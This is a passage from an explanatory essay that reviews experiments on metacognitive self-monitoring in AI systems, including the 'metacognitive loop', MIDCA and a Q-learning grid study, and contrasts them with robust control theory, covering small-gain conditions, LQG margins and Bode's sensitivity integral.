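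Systems can also learn what to expect. The reinforcement learner recorded its average reward per turn, the time between rewards and the reward it received in each square, and expected these to stay much the same. It learned the normal values itself, but people chose which quantities it recorded. Anderson and Perlis found that time between rewards was an extremely important indicator, while average reward per turn was not particularly useful. A system can also learn to treat an existing fault as normal, as when a robot whose brake has dragged since its first day learns to expect slow movement.

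Anderson and colleagues found that monitoring helped reinforcement learners cope with changed rewards, but this result was not enough to support the team's general claim. Schmill and colleagues concede that designers could easily have anticipated all the metacognition in that example and written it into the learner. They planned a simulated Mars rover with many interacting parts as a better test.

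By 2012, Perlis and Cox could list several hosts for the general version, including search-and-rescue robots, real and simulated rovers, a simulated air traffic control system and a dialogue program. When one of the search-and-rescue robots collided with things more often than expected, for example, the loop adjusted the robot's speed, distance from obstacles and planning time. In their final project report, they say that the loop improved performance in every kind of system they tried, but they give no figures. But people did a good deal of work to prepare the loop for at least one host. According to the report, the team built a complete set of networks for dialogue by studying earlier research and running experiments in which people talked to chatbots.

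In a stronger test, researchers would freeze the networks, attach them to a new host and let outsiders choose the perturbations. If the loop recovered about as well as it did on familiar hosts, that would support the claim that failures fall into a few general types.

### Is it more than updating beliefs?

Another objection is that much of this may not need metacognition. *Review of Metareasoning*, which discusses a 2011 book on reasoning about reasoning, cites one contributor's example of a robot that expects an office at the end of a corridor and finds a cupboard. The reviewer asks why ordinary belief updating would not be enough. The same question applies to the late friend, since a program could revise its belief about when he will arrive without reasoning about its own reasoning.

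Anderson and Perlis give a partial answer with an imagined robot geologist on Mars. When it labels almost every rock "unknown", it first tests itself on rocks of known types. It identifies them all correctly, so its classifier is working and the problem may lie in its categories. It sorts the unknown rocks into four groups and sends the results to Earth. Scientists there reply that one group is a new kind of rock and two others are the same kind. A program that could only update its beliefs about the original rock types would never have added a new one.

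This answer depends on what the designer allows a program to change. Some statistical methods can add categories when the data require it, and they need not be called metacognitive. Cox, Oates and Perlis (2011) concede in a footnote to *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* that two of the loop's demonstrations, in robot navigation and reinforcement learning, were not metacognitive in the strict sense. In both, the loop monitored and adjusted behaviour, but the programs had no explicit store of beliefs to reason about. The label matters little for brittleness, because a stuck robot benefits from detecting that it is stuck whatever the method is called.

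### Meta-AQUA and MIDCA

Cox, Oates and Perlis also listed more practical limits. The loop had only a weak model of perception and could not interpret complicated situations. It had no model of memory, so it could not reason about why it had failed to recall something. It also had no model of itself for judging which tasks it was good at, and no measure of confidence to indicate whether it was getting closer to an answer.

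They compared it with Meta-AQUA, an earlier program by Cox that reads stories and tries to explain the characters' actions. When an explanation fails, Meta-AQUA examines a record of its own reasoning and looks for a similar failure in a library of stored cases. It then sets a learning goal and plans how to reach it. For example, if a man calls his new acquaintance Bill instead of John, the underlying fault may be in how he retrieves names from memory, and correcting the name alone would leave that fault in place.

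Besides violated expectations, Meta-AQUA could also respond to failed attempts to form an expectation and to events it had not tried to predict. This weakens the objection about foresight, although the program still needed some way to recognise that an event needed explaining. Like the loop, it had no model of itself and no memory of its own past experiences. Since it only read stories, it also had no model of action.

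Cox, Oates and Perlis proposed to combine the strengths of both in MIDCA, the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture. One cycle perceives the world, interprets it, sets goals, plans and acts. A second cycle does the same kind of work on the first, monitoring its reasoning and changing it where necessary. *MIDCA*, by Cox and Oates, reports that the team began building the system between 2012 and 2013 from Meta-AQUA and an existing planning program. A 2016 paper, also called *MIDCA*, describes a version that creates its own new goals in surprising situations.

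*Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes the first complete metacognitive cycle, which came later. The cycle uses expectations about the program's own reasoning. Each expectation specifies the mental state that should follow a process, given the mental state before it. For example, if the program has a goal and runs its planner, a plan should then exist. If there is no plan, the program's reasoning has gone wrong, whatever the state of the world.

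Their main example is an agent that looks after a garden. It sprays weedkiller on an invasive plant and a native plant beside it dies, because the agent's model of spraying leaves out the effect on neighbouring plants. The agent detects the unexpected death but cannot explain it, which violates a second expectation, that trying to explain a discrepancy will succeed. The metacognitive cycle then searches a library for a pattern that matches this kind of failure and sets a goal to learn what is missing. In other cases it can switch to a different method of reasoning or change the agent's goals.

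These expectations handle unforeseen failures better than the earlier versions did. MIDCA has only eight kinds of mental action, and its designers know what each should produce, so they can write the expectations once and use them in any domain, from gardens to rovers. But the expectations only check whether a plan or an explanation exists, not whether it is correct. Cox and colleagues note that if the agent saw another gardener spraying nearby, it could explain the plant's death without any metacognitive failure. An agent that wrongly blamed that gardener would pass the same check and keep spraying.

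MIDCA can also act before anything has failed. If the agent has to suspend a goal for lack of resources, it can predict that planning for the goal would fail and ask another agent to take it over. This partly addresses the problem of a vehicle that makes good progress up to the edge of a cliff, but it works only for failures the agent can predict.

MIDCA needs extra computation because it runs a whole metacognitive cycle after every phase of ordinary reasoning, or six times in each ordinary cycle. Anderson and Perlis had in mind much lighter, occasional intervention. Caro (2019) also proposes a metacognitive cycle that detects failures of reasoning and memory, as part of an architecture called CARINA.

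By 2026, many agents built on language models follow a similar cycle without active logic or hand-built networks. A programming agent runs its code, reads the error message and tries another change. Its expectation is that the code will pass a test, which the agent can write itself, even for a situation its designers never considered. But if the agent has misunderstood the task, it may write a test that contains the same mistake, and its faulty code will then pass.

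## What did the experiments show?

The most thorough test of the metacognitive loop is a 2006 study by Anderson and colleagues, who added self-monitoring to a simple learning program and then changed its environment without warning in 22 different ways. Their most successful monitor raised the program's average post-change performance from 0.530 to 0.567, a gain of about 7 per cent, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. Monitoring helped most after drastic changes, and the cruder monitors made performance worse after small ones.

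### How the learner works

The program used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of numbers, called Q-values, with one for each action it can take in each situation. The Q-value estimates the reward the action will lead to, with later rewards counting for less. The program's policy is normally to take the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose the learner takes action *a* in situation *s*, receives reward *r* and ends up in situation *s*′. It then updates the table:

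Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max Q(*s*′, *b*) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here max Q(*s*′, *b*) is the highest Q-value among the actions *b* available in the new situation. The term in brackets is the difference between the action's value estimated from the latest experience and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference each update adds to the old estimate, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Anderson and colleagues set α to 0.5 and γ to 0.9.

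For example, if stepping into a corner earns 10 and ends the trip, the Q-value of that step rises from 0 to 5 on the first visit, then to 7.5, then to 8.75, and approaches 10. The Q-value of the step before it approaches 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the one before that approaches 8.1. In time, the learner can follow these values to the corner from anywhere on the grid.

A learner that always followed its table could miss better rewards elsewhere, so a Q-learner takes a random action with probability ε, the exploration rate. In this study ε was 0.05, or one step in twenty. Because a plain Q-learner never stops exploring and updating, it will eventually adapt to a change without a monitor. The experiment tested whether monitoring would make it adapt faster.

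### The grid and its 22 changes

The learner moved one square at a time on an eight-by-eight grid with a reward or penalty in each of two opposite corners. After reaching either corner, it started again from a random square. A pair of numbers such as [10, −10] gives the values of the two corners.

The learner took 10,000 steps with one pair of values, which was enough to learn a very good policy. The values then changed abruptly, and the learner took another 10,000 steps. Six starting pairs and six later pairs gave 22 distinct perturbations after the team removed duplicates. The team ran each 20 times and averaged the results.

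A learner's score was its average reward per step divided by the best average available in that environment. With rewards of [10, −10], the best policy always heads for the 10, which is seven steps away on average, so the best average is 10/7, or 1.43 per step. With [25, 5], it is 25/7, or 3.57. No learner could score a perfect 1, because random steps always waste some time.

Anderson and colleagues also estimated the size of each change:

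degree = *T*/16 + 3*V*⁺ + *V*⁻

*T* is the number of squares from which the learner should now head for the other corner. *V*⁺ counts penalties that became rewards, and *V*⁻ counts rewards that became penalties. A full reversal, from [10, −10] to [−10, 10], changes the best direction on all 64 squares and turns one penalty into a reward and one reward into a penalty, so its degree is 64/16 + 3 + 1 = 8. Changing [25, 5] to [5, 25] reverses every best direction but changes no signs, so its degree is 4. Changing [19, 21] to [21, 19] has degree 0 because the best directions stay the same.

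The plain learner did worse after larger changes, with a correlation of −0.85 between degree and performance (−1 would mean a perfectly straight-line decline). However, the team had chosen the weights in the formula with Q-learning's known difficulties in mind. For instance, they gave *V*⁺ a weight of 3 because a Q-learner rarely revisits a penalty. The correlation therefore partly reflects how they defined degree.

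### The monitors compared

The team tested five monitored versions against the plain learner. The averages cover all 10,000 steps after the change, in all runs.

| Version | Trigger | Response | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | none | none | 0.530 |
| Simple monitor | the expected reward fails to arrive three times in a row | erase the policy and start again | 0.545 |
| Sensitive monitor | three anomalies, each an unexpected reward, a wait three times as long as expected, or a fall in average reward to 85% of the expected level | erase the policy and start again | 0.546 |
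| Steady exploration | same as the sensitive monitor | raise ε to 0.8 for 2,000 steps | 0.510 |
| Decaying exploration | same as the sensitive monitor | raise ε to 0.8, then lower it evenly to 0.05 over 2,000 steps | 0.526 |
| Sophisticated monitor | three anomalies, each scored for seriousness | erase the policy if the total is above 7, otherwise explore more for 2,000 steps | 0.567 |

The simple monitor performed about equally well after every kind of change because it discarded what it had learned and started again. Its advantage over the plain learner, expressed as a ratio, correlated at 0.79 with the degree of change. This adds less than it seems to, because if the monitored learner's performance hardly varies, the ratio must rise wherever the plain learner's performance falls, and where it falls was already clear from the first correlation.

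The sophisticated monitor chose between a drastic response and a mild one by scoring each anomaly from 1 to 4. A long wait scored 2, as did a fall in average reward to below 80 per cent of the expected level. A penalty that had become a reward scored 4. A reward that had become a penalty scored 4 if the expected reward was above average, and 2 otherwise. An above-average reward that had shrunk by more than a quarter scored 3, and other unexpected rewards scored 1.

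For example, if a corner worth 35 drops to 15, three visits to it score 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, and the monitor erases the policy. If the corners change from [19, 21] to [21, 19], three surprises score only 3. The monitor divides this total by 10 and adds the result to ε, which rises from 0.05 to 0.35 and then falls back over 2,000 steps.

This version also had two safeguards against overreaction. After a long wait or a fall in average reward, it ignored further anomalies of those two types for 50 steps. After each response, it waited 2,000 steps before responding again, so the repair had time to work.

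### Where monitoring did harm

The change from [19, 21] to [21, 19] shows the danger of a drastic response. The old policy is still the best one, so the plain learner loses almost nothing. The simple monitor correctly detects that the rewards have changed, but it then erases a good policy and performs much worse than the plain learner while relearning it.

The sensitive monitor reacted faster to large changes but also responded to minor fluctuations. In some runs it used three or four policies, although the environment changed only once and two would have been enough. Its average was almost the same as the simple monitor's.

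The two exploration versions kept the old policy but spent many steps on random moves, and both averaged slightly less than the plain learner. They did better over the last 2,000 steps, when steady exploration averaged 0.70 and decaying exploration 0.66, compared with 0.64 for the sensitive monitor and 0.60 for the plain learner.

The ranking therefore depends on how long the test lasts. Over 10,000 steps, steady exploration fell behind the plain learner by 0.020 × 10,000 = 200 points. By the end it was gaining 0.10 points per step on the plain learner, and at that rate it would have caught up after another 2,000 steps. If the environment changed every 10,000 steps, each change would come before it caught up.

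The sophisticated monitor had the highest average performance but could do worse than the sensitive one after the largest changes. If the learner avoided a corner whose value had changed, the monitor had only part of the evidence. It could then underestimate the change and increase exploration when it should have erased the policy.

The team's papers are inconsistent about whether this monitor ever did worse than the standard learner. In 2005, Anderson and Perlis wrote that a monitored learner could "always perform at least as well as" a standard one, but they also reported "some under-performance" by the sophisticated monitor after mid-range changes. The 2006 paper repeats the stronger claim, that this monitor did as well or better in all cases. The under-performance may have been relative to the sensitive monitor, but Haidarian and colleagues mentioned it in 2010 while comparing the sophisticated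 monitor with standard learners. Either way, the monitor's average was higher, but it is doubtful that it always did at least as well as the standard learner.

### The reward that nobody collects

A penalty that turns into a reward is especially hard to discover, because the learner has learned to avoid it. In one of the 22 cases, the corners change from [10, −10] to [5, 25]. The plain learner keeps going to the first corner and collecting 5, a fifth of the ideal, until a random step takes it into the other corner.

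That can take a long time. Only two of the 62 possible starting squares are next to the other corner, and from either one, the chance of a random step into the corner is 0.05 × ¼ = 0.0125, so about one trip in 2,480 leads there directly. At seven steps per trip, that takes about 17,000 steps on average, but the test ended after 10,000. Longer detours improve the odds only slightly.

A monitor helps in this case because the reward in the first corner has also changed. Three rewards of 5 where the learner expected 10 are enough to trigger a response, and erasing the policy gives the learner a new chance to find the reward of 25. If the first corner had still given 10, no expectation would have failed and the monitor would not have responded.

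A full reversal caused a different problem for the simple monitor, which reacted only after three unexpectedly low rewards in a row. The learner can enter each corner from two neighbouring squares. Once it receives −10 instead of 10, the Q-value of the step it took drops to 10 + 0.5 × (−10 − 10) = 0. After one such visit from each side, it enters the corner again only by chance, so the third low reward may be slow to come. Meanwhile, the Q-values of earlier steps are still high, so the learner keeps returning to the area. The sensitive monitor reacted sooner because it also counted a long wait for a reward as an anomaly.

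Anderson and colleagues suggested another remedy, based on an idea from the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling. While exploring, a learner would favour the actions it had tried least often in each situation. This would lead it to revisit areas it had neglected, but some of those might still be dangerous.

### When monitoring pays

The team gave a general condition for monitoring to improve performance:

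*D* × *V* > *F* × *I*

*D* is the number of true detections over some period, and *V* is their average value. *F* is the number of false alarms, and *I* is the average performance lost by responding to one. Both *V* and *I* are measured as the area between the performance curves with and without the response.

In an invented example, a true detection gains 300 points and a false alarm loses 100, so monitoring is worthwhile if there are fewer than three false alarms for each true detection. A monitor that raises one false alarm every 10,000 steps gains a net 200 points over that period if it also detects one real change. If the environment changes only once in 100,000 steps, the same monitor gains 300 points and loses 1,000. A monitor can therefore be useful in an environment that changes often but harmful in a stable one. Waiting for three anomalies reduces false alarms but delays the response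 to real changes.

*V* can also be negative. The simple monitor correctly detected that [19, 21] had changed, but its response did more harm than the change. The value of detection therefore depends on which changes occur and how well the response suits them. The 7 per cent average gives all 22 changes equal weight and would probably be smaller in an environment where most changes were small.

Anderson and colleagues also tried to account for the computing resources a system uses. Their full formula divides performance by resources used, then multiplies the result by the relative value of performance and resources. This does not work as they intended. In their example, one system produces 1 unit of performance from 1 unit of resources, and another produces 2 units from 10. If performance is worth $1 a unit and resources cost $0.10 a unit, they conclude that the second system is worth twice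 as much. But under their formula, the first system scores five times higher, because multiplying both scores by the same number cannot change their ratio. Subtracting the costs instead gives $0.90 for the first and $1.00 for the second. The error hardly affects the grid results, since the monitors needed almost no extra computation.

### How much the grid results prove

The team acknowledged that a grid with two rewards is a toy problem, but argued that its simplicity strengthened their case, because they expected recovery to be harder in more complex environments. If a learner struggles with change even on a small grid, the problem is probably common. This argument supports the claim that plain learners need help, but not that these monitors would help elsewhere. Erasing everything a learner has learned does little harm on a grid that takes a few thousand steps to learn, but could be ruinous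 if the learning had taken months.

The team also designed the later monitors to correct faults they had seen in the earlier ones, and tested all the monitors on the same 22 perturbations. The sophisticated monitor depended on many hand-set numbers, including the score of 7 for erasing a policy and the 2,000-step wait. A fairer test would have fixed these numbers first and then used new perturbations. To reduce the reliance on hand-set numbers, group members Paisner, Perlis and Cox later developed a detector that sets its own threshold from examples of normal operation, described in *Symbolic Anomaly Detection and Assessment Using Growing Neural Gas*. On simulated deliveries, it did slightly worse than the best hand-picked threshold.

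The plain learner was also a weak baseline in that its exploration rate stayed at 0.05 throughout, although the team's own results showed that more exploration improved performance later on. They did not test plain learners with other rates or better methods of exploring, so some of the gain might have been possible without monitoring. They also tested two other learning methods, SARSA and prioritized sweeping, which responded to changes much as Q-learning did. From this they concluded that monitoring would help those methods equally.

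Schmill and colleagues concede that designers could have hard-coded the responses, and Cox and colleagues concede that this version was not strictly metacognitive. These concessions also limit what the study can establish. It is good evidence that detecting a change and choosing a suitable response can speed up relearning, but it provides little evidence about whether a general-purpose loop can diagnose failures that its designers did not expect.

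The grid may understate the value of monitoring, because even the plain learner would eventually recover. Many systems stop learning before they go into use, since continued learning could make their behaviour drift and random actions could be dangerous. A change can then reduce such a system's performance until somebody or something intervenes. Anderson and colleagues made this argument but did not test it.

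### Trains, words and tanks

The team's work on dialogue addresses failures that practice alone would not fix. Anderson and colleagues call these barrier perturbations, obstacles that stop all progress on a task until the system deals with them. One example is a word the program does not know.

The team first addressed the confusion over "the Boston train" in TRAINS-96, an existing program that let people direct simulated trains in ordinary English. When the user objected and repeated the command, the original version sent the same train again. The monitored version chose a different train, or asked the user for the train's name if there was no other train in Boston.

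ALFRED, the later dialogue program, could also ask about language. When a user typed "Send the Metro to Boston", the original system replied only that it could not process the request. ALFRED asked what "Metro" meant, learned that it was another name for the Metroliner, and carried out the command. It could do this because it stored facts about a word separately from facts about the thing the word names, so it could represent a word even when it had only the spelling. It could learn new commands in the same way, provided the user explained them using commands it already had.

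Haidarian and colleagues describe a similar problem with names. A program hears about a man and assumes he is its unmarried friend John. It then learns that the man has a wife, and the user starts calling him John. To make sense of this, the program has to conclude that two people are named John.

The new version clearly improved on the original train program in these examples, since the original could not complete either request. But the team does not report how many conversations it tested, how often each version failed or how often the new one asked an unnecessary question. The last figure matters because a program that asked about every unusual phrase would misunderstand less but could be too tiresome to use.

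The team also monitored a neural network that steered a robot. The monitor recorded collisions and their circumstances. It could then retrain the network on particular inputs or restart it with different settings. Anderson and Perlis report that the robot behaved better during training and learned faster, but they give no figures.

The most ambitious demonstration was the Bolo tank program, which learned to disable hostile gun posts, called pillboxes, before driving over them. Existing Bolo programs relied on hand-written routines and fell easily into traps, according to Schmill and colleagues, and human players usually beat even the best of them by a wide margin. The team's program began with a plan that worked only on neutral pillboxes, since the hostile ones had armour as well as guns.

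The program expected its tank to survive, so the first loss was an anomaly. Haidarian and colleagues report that it then compared its successes with its failures and found that only pillboxes with intact armour had destroyed the tank. It looked for an action that would reduce the armour but had no record of one. So it ranked all its actions by how likely each seemed to help and tried them in that order until it found that firing at a pillbox worked.

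This goes well beyond the grid experiment, because the program learned an effect of firing that nobody had told it about and used the discovery to repair its plan. The designers still supplied the expectation of survival and a sensor that detected the tank's destruction. They do not report how many tanks the program lost, how often it found the answer or how it scored against an unmonitored player.

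The game also gave the program a new tank whenever one was destroyed, so it could keep experimenting. A rover on Mars could not do this, because the first such failure would destroy it.

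## What does control theory mean by robustness?

A system that cannot survive a first failure has to be ready for a change before it happens. Designers can sometimes prove that a system is ready by using control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines and processes on target. They choose a set of possible systems, called the uncertainty set, and then look for one controller that works for all of them. The proof covers every system in the set, but no others.

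### Feedback and stability

Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, describe feedback as comparing a signal with its desired value and using the difference to compute a correction. Their opening example is the Keck telescope in Hawaii, whose ten-metre mirror consists of 36 segments. Sensors measure the displacement between neighbouring segments, and three actuators behind each segment push it back into line.

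A feedback loop is stable if errors die away after a disturbance. Feedback can cause instability, as when someone in a shower keeps turning the tap too far and the water alternates between scalding and freezing.

The telescope's designers faced two kinds of uncertainty. Wind, temperature and the changing direction of gravity disturb the mirror, and no model describes the mirror exactly. The course notes *Uncertainty (in) modelling* list other reasons a model may be wrong: parts wear, products of the same type differ, and engineers often prefer a simple model to an accurate one. According to the notes, a robust controller is by convention fixed, while an adaptive controller adjusts itself during use.

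"Robust" means little on its own, because a system can be robust to one set of perturbations and fragile to another. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) require anyone who uses the word to name the system, the property that should stay the same, and the set of perturbations.

### One controller, many systems

Suppose that a motor has to keep a cart on a mark. The cart's distance from the mark at step *t* is *x*(*t*), and the controller sends the motor a command *u*(*t*), so that

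*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *b* × *u*(*t*).

The number *b* is the strength of the motor, which the designer believes to be 1. The controller uses the rule *u* = −*kx*, where *k* sets how strongly it corrects an error. Putting the rule into the equation gives

*x*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *bk*) × *x*(*t*).

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − *bk*. The error shrinks to zero only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so *bk* must be between 0 and 2. A controller with *k* = 1 therefore works for every motor strength *b* between 0 and 2.

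| Motor strength *b* | Factor per step | Size of an error of 1 after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as expected) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 2.6 |
| 0 (dead motor) | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 (reversed and weaker) | 1.5 | 58 |

When the factor is negative, the cart overshoots the mark. Successive overshoots shrink at 1.9 and grow at 2.1. A reversed motor drives the cart further away in the same direction, and the controller makes the error worse by responding with ever stronger commands.

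A smaller *k* tolerates stronger motors. Reducing *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises the upper limit on *b* from 2 to 4, but a motor of the expected strength then halves the error at each step instead of removing it in one step. *k* must be positive for a normal motor and negative for a reversed one, so no fixed controller of this form is robust if the uncertainty set contains both.

### The small-gain condition

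Most real systems respond differently to slow and fast signals, so one number such as *b* cannot describe the uncertainty. Doyle and colleagues write the possible systems as

*P*̃ = (1 + *W*Δ) × *P*.

*P* is the designer's model of the plant, the system to be controlled, and *P*̃ is what the plant may really be. The weight *W* sets the largest relative error in the model at each frequency, and it usually grows with frequency because models are less accurate for fast behaviour. Δ is any unknown stable system that multiplies a signal's size by at most 1. Varying Δ gives every *P*̃ in the uncertainty set. This uncertainty is called multiplicative because the error multiplies the model.

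If the controller is *C*, the loop's response to a command is *T* = *PC*/(1 + *PC*). Provided that the loop is stable for the model itself, it is stable for every plant in the set exactly when

‖*WT*‖∞ < 1.

The bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest value over all frequencies. The condition works because a modelling error sends a signal around the loop and back to where it started. On each trip, *W*Δ and *T* multiply the signal's size, and if their combined effect is always below 1, the signal cannot build up.

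The same condition holds for systems that run in steps, so we can check it against the cart. With *b* = 1 and *k* = 1, *T* delays a command by one step without changing its size, so its magnitude is 1 at every frequency. The condition then requires *W* to be below 1, which limits the relative error in *b* to less than 100 per cent in either direction. This puts *b* between 0 and 2, as before.

If the condition fails, some plant in the set makes the loop unstable. The test is therefore exact for the set, but the set may be larger than necessary. In one of the textbook's examples, the only uncertainty is a delay of up to a tenth of a second. To apply the test, the designer has to cover the possible delays with a larger set that includes many plants that could never occur. A controller that passes the test may therefore be more cautious than it needs to be.

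Stability also doesn't guarantee good performance. In another of the textbook's examples, the gain is known only to lie between 0.1 and 10. Taking the midpoint, 5.05, as the model gives *W* = 4.95/5.05, or about 0.98, which is just small enough for the cart. With *k* = 1/5.05, the cart's controller is stable over this hundredfold range of motor strengths, but at either end of the range the error takes about 35 steps to halve. Engineers therefore distinguish robust stability from robust performance, which requires the loop to perform well for every plant in the set.

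The designer still has to choose *W*, for example by measuring the plant's response several times and making *W* large enough to cover the variation. This method does not account for changes that never occurred during the measurements, and Doyle and colleagues accept that moving from a model to the real system always takes a "leap of faith".

### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

A controller that is optimal for the expected conditions is not necessarily robust. A linear-quadratic regulator minimises a weighted total of squared errors and squared control effort. When it can measure the plant's whole state, it stays stable even if the actuator has little more than half the strength the designer assumed. Sensors usually measure only part of the state, with some noise, so engineers add a Kalman filter to estimate the state. The combination is called an LQG regulator.

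Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked whether the combination kept any such safety margin. The whole abstract reads "There are none."

He proved it with a plant that has only two state variables. Let *q* be the weight the designer gives to errors relative to control effort, and σ the assumed strength of random disturbances. The loop is unstable once the actuator is stronger than assumed by the fraction 1/(*df*), where *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ).

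| *q* and σ | Excess actuator strength that makes the loop unstable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

Every controller in the table is optimal for its own model, yet the last one fails if the actuator is stronger than modeled by one part in ten thousand. Doyle noted that engineers had often regarded these adjustments, a lower weight on control effort and a higher assumed disturbance, as ways to make a loop less sensitive.

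The result means that an optimal LQG regulator may be robust or fragile, so designers have to test the margins of each design. Brittleness in this case comes from a design method that does not account for neighbouring systems, and a designer can avoid it by stating an uncertainty set.

### Bode's integral

Another limit remains even when the model is perfect. Suppose wind adds a displacement *d*(*t*) to the cart's position, and *b* and *k* are both 1. At each step the controller cancels the displacement it has just measured, so the remaining error is *d*(*t* + 1) − *d*(*t*), the change in the wind's displacement since the last step. The controller removes a steady displacement completely. But if the wind pushes the cart one unit to the right and one to the left on alternate steps, every correction comes a step late, and the error is twice as large as it would be without the controller.

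Engineers measure this effect at each frequency with the sensitivity, *S* = 1/(1 + *PC*), which gives the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback.

| Time for the wind to complete one cycle | Sensitivity with *k* = 1 | Sensitivity with *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 steps | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 6 steps | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 2 steps | 2.00 | 1.33 |

The gentler controller amplifies fast wind less but suppresses slow wind less too. Hendrik Bode's integral shows that a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. For systems in continuous time, it is

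∫ ln|*S*(*j*ω)| dω = π × Σ Re(*pᵢ*),

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity. The *pᵢ* are the unstable poles of the plant and controller, and their real parts, Re(*pᵢ*), give the rates at which the system would run away without feedback. If there are none, the right-hand side is zero. Since ln ½ = −ln 2, halving the sensitivity over one band of frequencies then has to be balanced by, for example, doubling it over another band of the same width. Unstable systems are worse off because the increases must outweigh the reductions.

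The formula assumes that the loop's response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, derive the version for discrete-time systems, which also depends on the unstable poles. The cart has no unstable poles, so the average of ln|*S*| over all frequencies is zero for both controllers in the table.

Doyle and colleagues point out that in continuous time the formula alone does not imply a high peak, since a designer could in principle spread the increase thinly over an unlimited range of high frequencies. Stein (2003), in the printed version of a 1989 lecture, replied that no physical loop responds precisely over an unlimited range, because sensors, computers and flexible structures all restrict the range a designer can use. He compared the designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt around but never get rid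 of it.

Stein's example was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some speeds it was so unstable that it had an unstable pole at 6 radians per second, and its hardware could respond reliably only up to about 40. The designers wanted low sensitivity up to 3 radians per second, rising in proportion to frequency and then staying level up to 40. By Bode's integral, the lowest possible level is

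*e*^((6π + 3)/40) ≈ 1.7.

A stable aircraft with the X-29's hardware could have achieved a peak sensitivity of *e*^(3/40), or about 1.08. Several teams looked for a controller that would give the X-29 the usual military safety margins and found none, so the aircraft needed an exemption to fly.

### Robust yet fragile

Bode's integral describes a trade-off between disturbances at different frequencies. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, found a similar trade-off between expected and unexpected events. They modelled a forest as a 32-by-32 grid in which each square is empty or holds a tree. If a spark lands on a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The designer knows where sparks are likely to land and arranges the trees so that as many as possible survive on average.

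In a dense forest planted at random, most trees are connected, so one spark can burn nearly everything. The optimised forests had regular blocks of trees separated by firebreaks, and trees could still cover more than 90 per cent of the grid after an average fire. The blocks were smaller where sparks were more likely.

This arrangement depends on the forecast being right. Imagine 1,000 trees in a row, with one firebreak in the middle and ten more to place. If 99 per cent of sparks land in the western half, the best plan puts all ten there, making eleven small blocks in the west and one block of 500 trees in the east. Another plan puts five in each half.

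| Where sparks land | Average loss, optimised plan | Average loss, even plan |
|---|---|---|
| 99% in the west | 50 trees | 83 trees |
| equally in both halves | 273 trees | 83 trees |

Carlson and Doyle's forests were also very sensitive to flaws, because a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. They argue that power grids, computer networks and living organisms are similarly robust to the uncertainties that shaped them and hypersensitive to others. Alderson and Doyle call such systems "robust yet fragile".

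Carlson and Doyle stress that the forest is a toy model, and it does not prove that every optimised system behaves this way. They also say that a designer can protect against further hazards by accepting a lower yield, as the even plan does. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a stricter result for one class of systems, with evidence that networks with linear dynamics cannot have both the best possible robustness and the best possible performance.

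### What the limits mean for recovery

Anderson and Perlis hoped for systems that recover from changes nobody specified in advance. Under control theory, no system can recover from every change. A cart with a dead motor cannot return to its target position, however well it diagnoses the fault. Stein adds that a feedback loop containing an unstable system is only locally stable, because every actuator has a maximum force.

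For example, let *x*(*t* + 1) = 1.2*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*), where the controller can set *u* anywhere from −1 to 1. At *x* = 5, the state would grow by 1 per step without control, so the strongest correction can only hold it steady. Above 5, it keeps growing whatever the controller does. If the controller fails at *x* = 3, leaving *u* = 0, the state goes to 3.6, 4.32 and 5.18 over the next three steps. A monitor that waited for three anomalies before acting, as several did in the grid experiment, would act too late.

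Within such limits, though, a system may be able to recover from a change that no fixed controller could withstand. Suppose the cart's motor reverses, so that *b* becomes −0.5. A monitor could detect the error growing from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25 and change *k* from 1 to −1, after which the error would halve at each step. The monitor must diagnose the fault correctly, because the same change to *k* at *b* = 2.1 would roughly triple the error at each step. It can tell the two faults apart by checking whether the error changes sign.

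Bode's integral describes how a working loop handles disturbances. It does not limit how fast a system can replace a controller that no longer suits the plant, so it does not rule out this kind of repair. The classical formula also assumes a linear controller with fixed settings, but adapting does not by itself free a controller from such trade-offs. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) extends the formula to nonlinear systems, and *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes related limits that hold for any stabilising controller that cannot see the future, including one that learns.

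A repair mechanism can also fail. Alderson and Doyle regard automatic control as the main source of fragility in complex systems, because the mechanisms that protect a system in normal conditions can do great harm when they malfunction. When the first Ariane 5 rocket's flight computer crashed, control switched to a backup that had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. A metacognitive loop would be equally useless if it shared a faulty sensor or a mistaken assumption with its host.

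### A guarantee or a recovery

The two goals ask different things of a designer.

| | Robust control | Perturbation tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know in advance | a model of the system and a limit on how wrong it can be | what acceptable performance looks like, and some repairs that might restore it |
| What the designer can guarantee | the chosen property, for every system in the set | nothing in general, although tests can measure how often and how fast performance returns |
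| What happens after a change outside the set | the controller keeps applying the same rule, which may still work or may make things worse | recovery depends on detecting the trouble and finding a suitable repair in time |

Perturbation tolerance requires less knowledge of what might change than robust control does, but it offers much less assurance. Robust control's assurance applies only if the real system is in the set of possible systems assumed in the design, and the mathematics cannot show whether it is.

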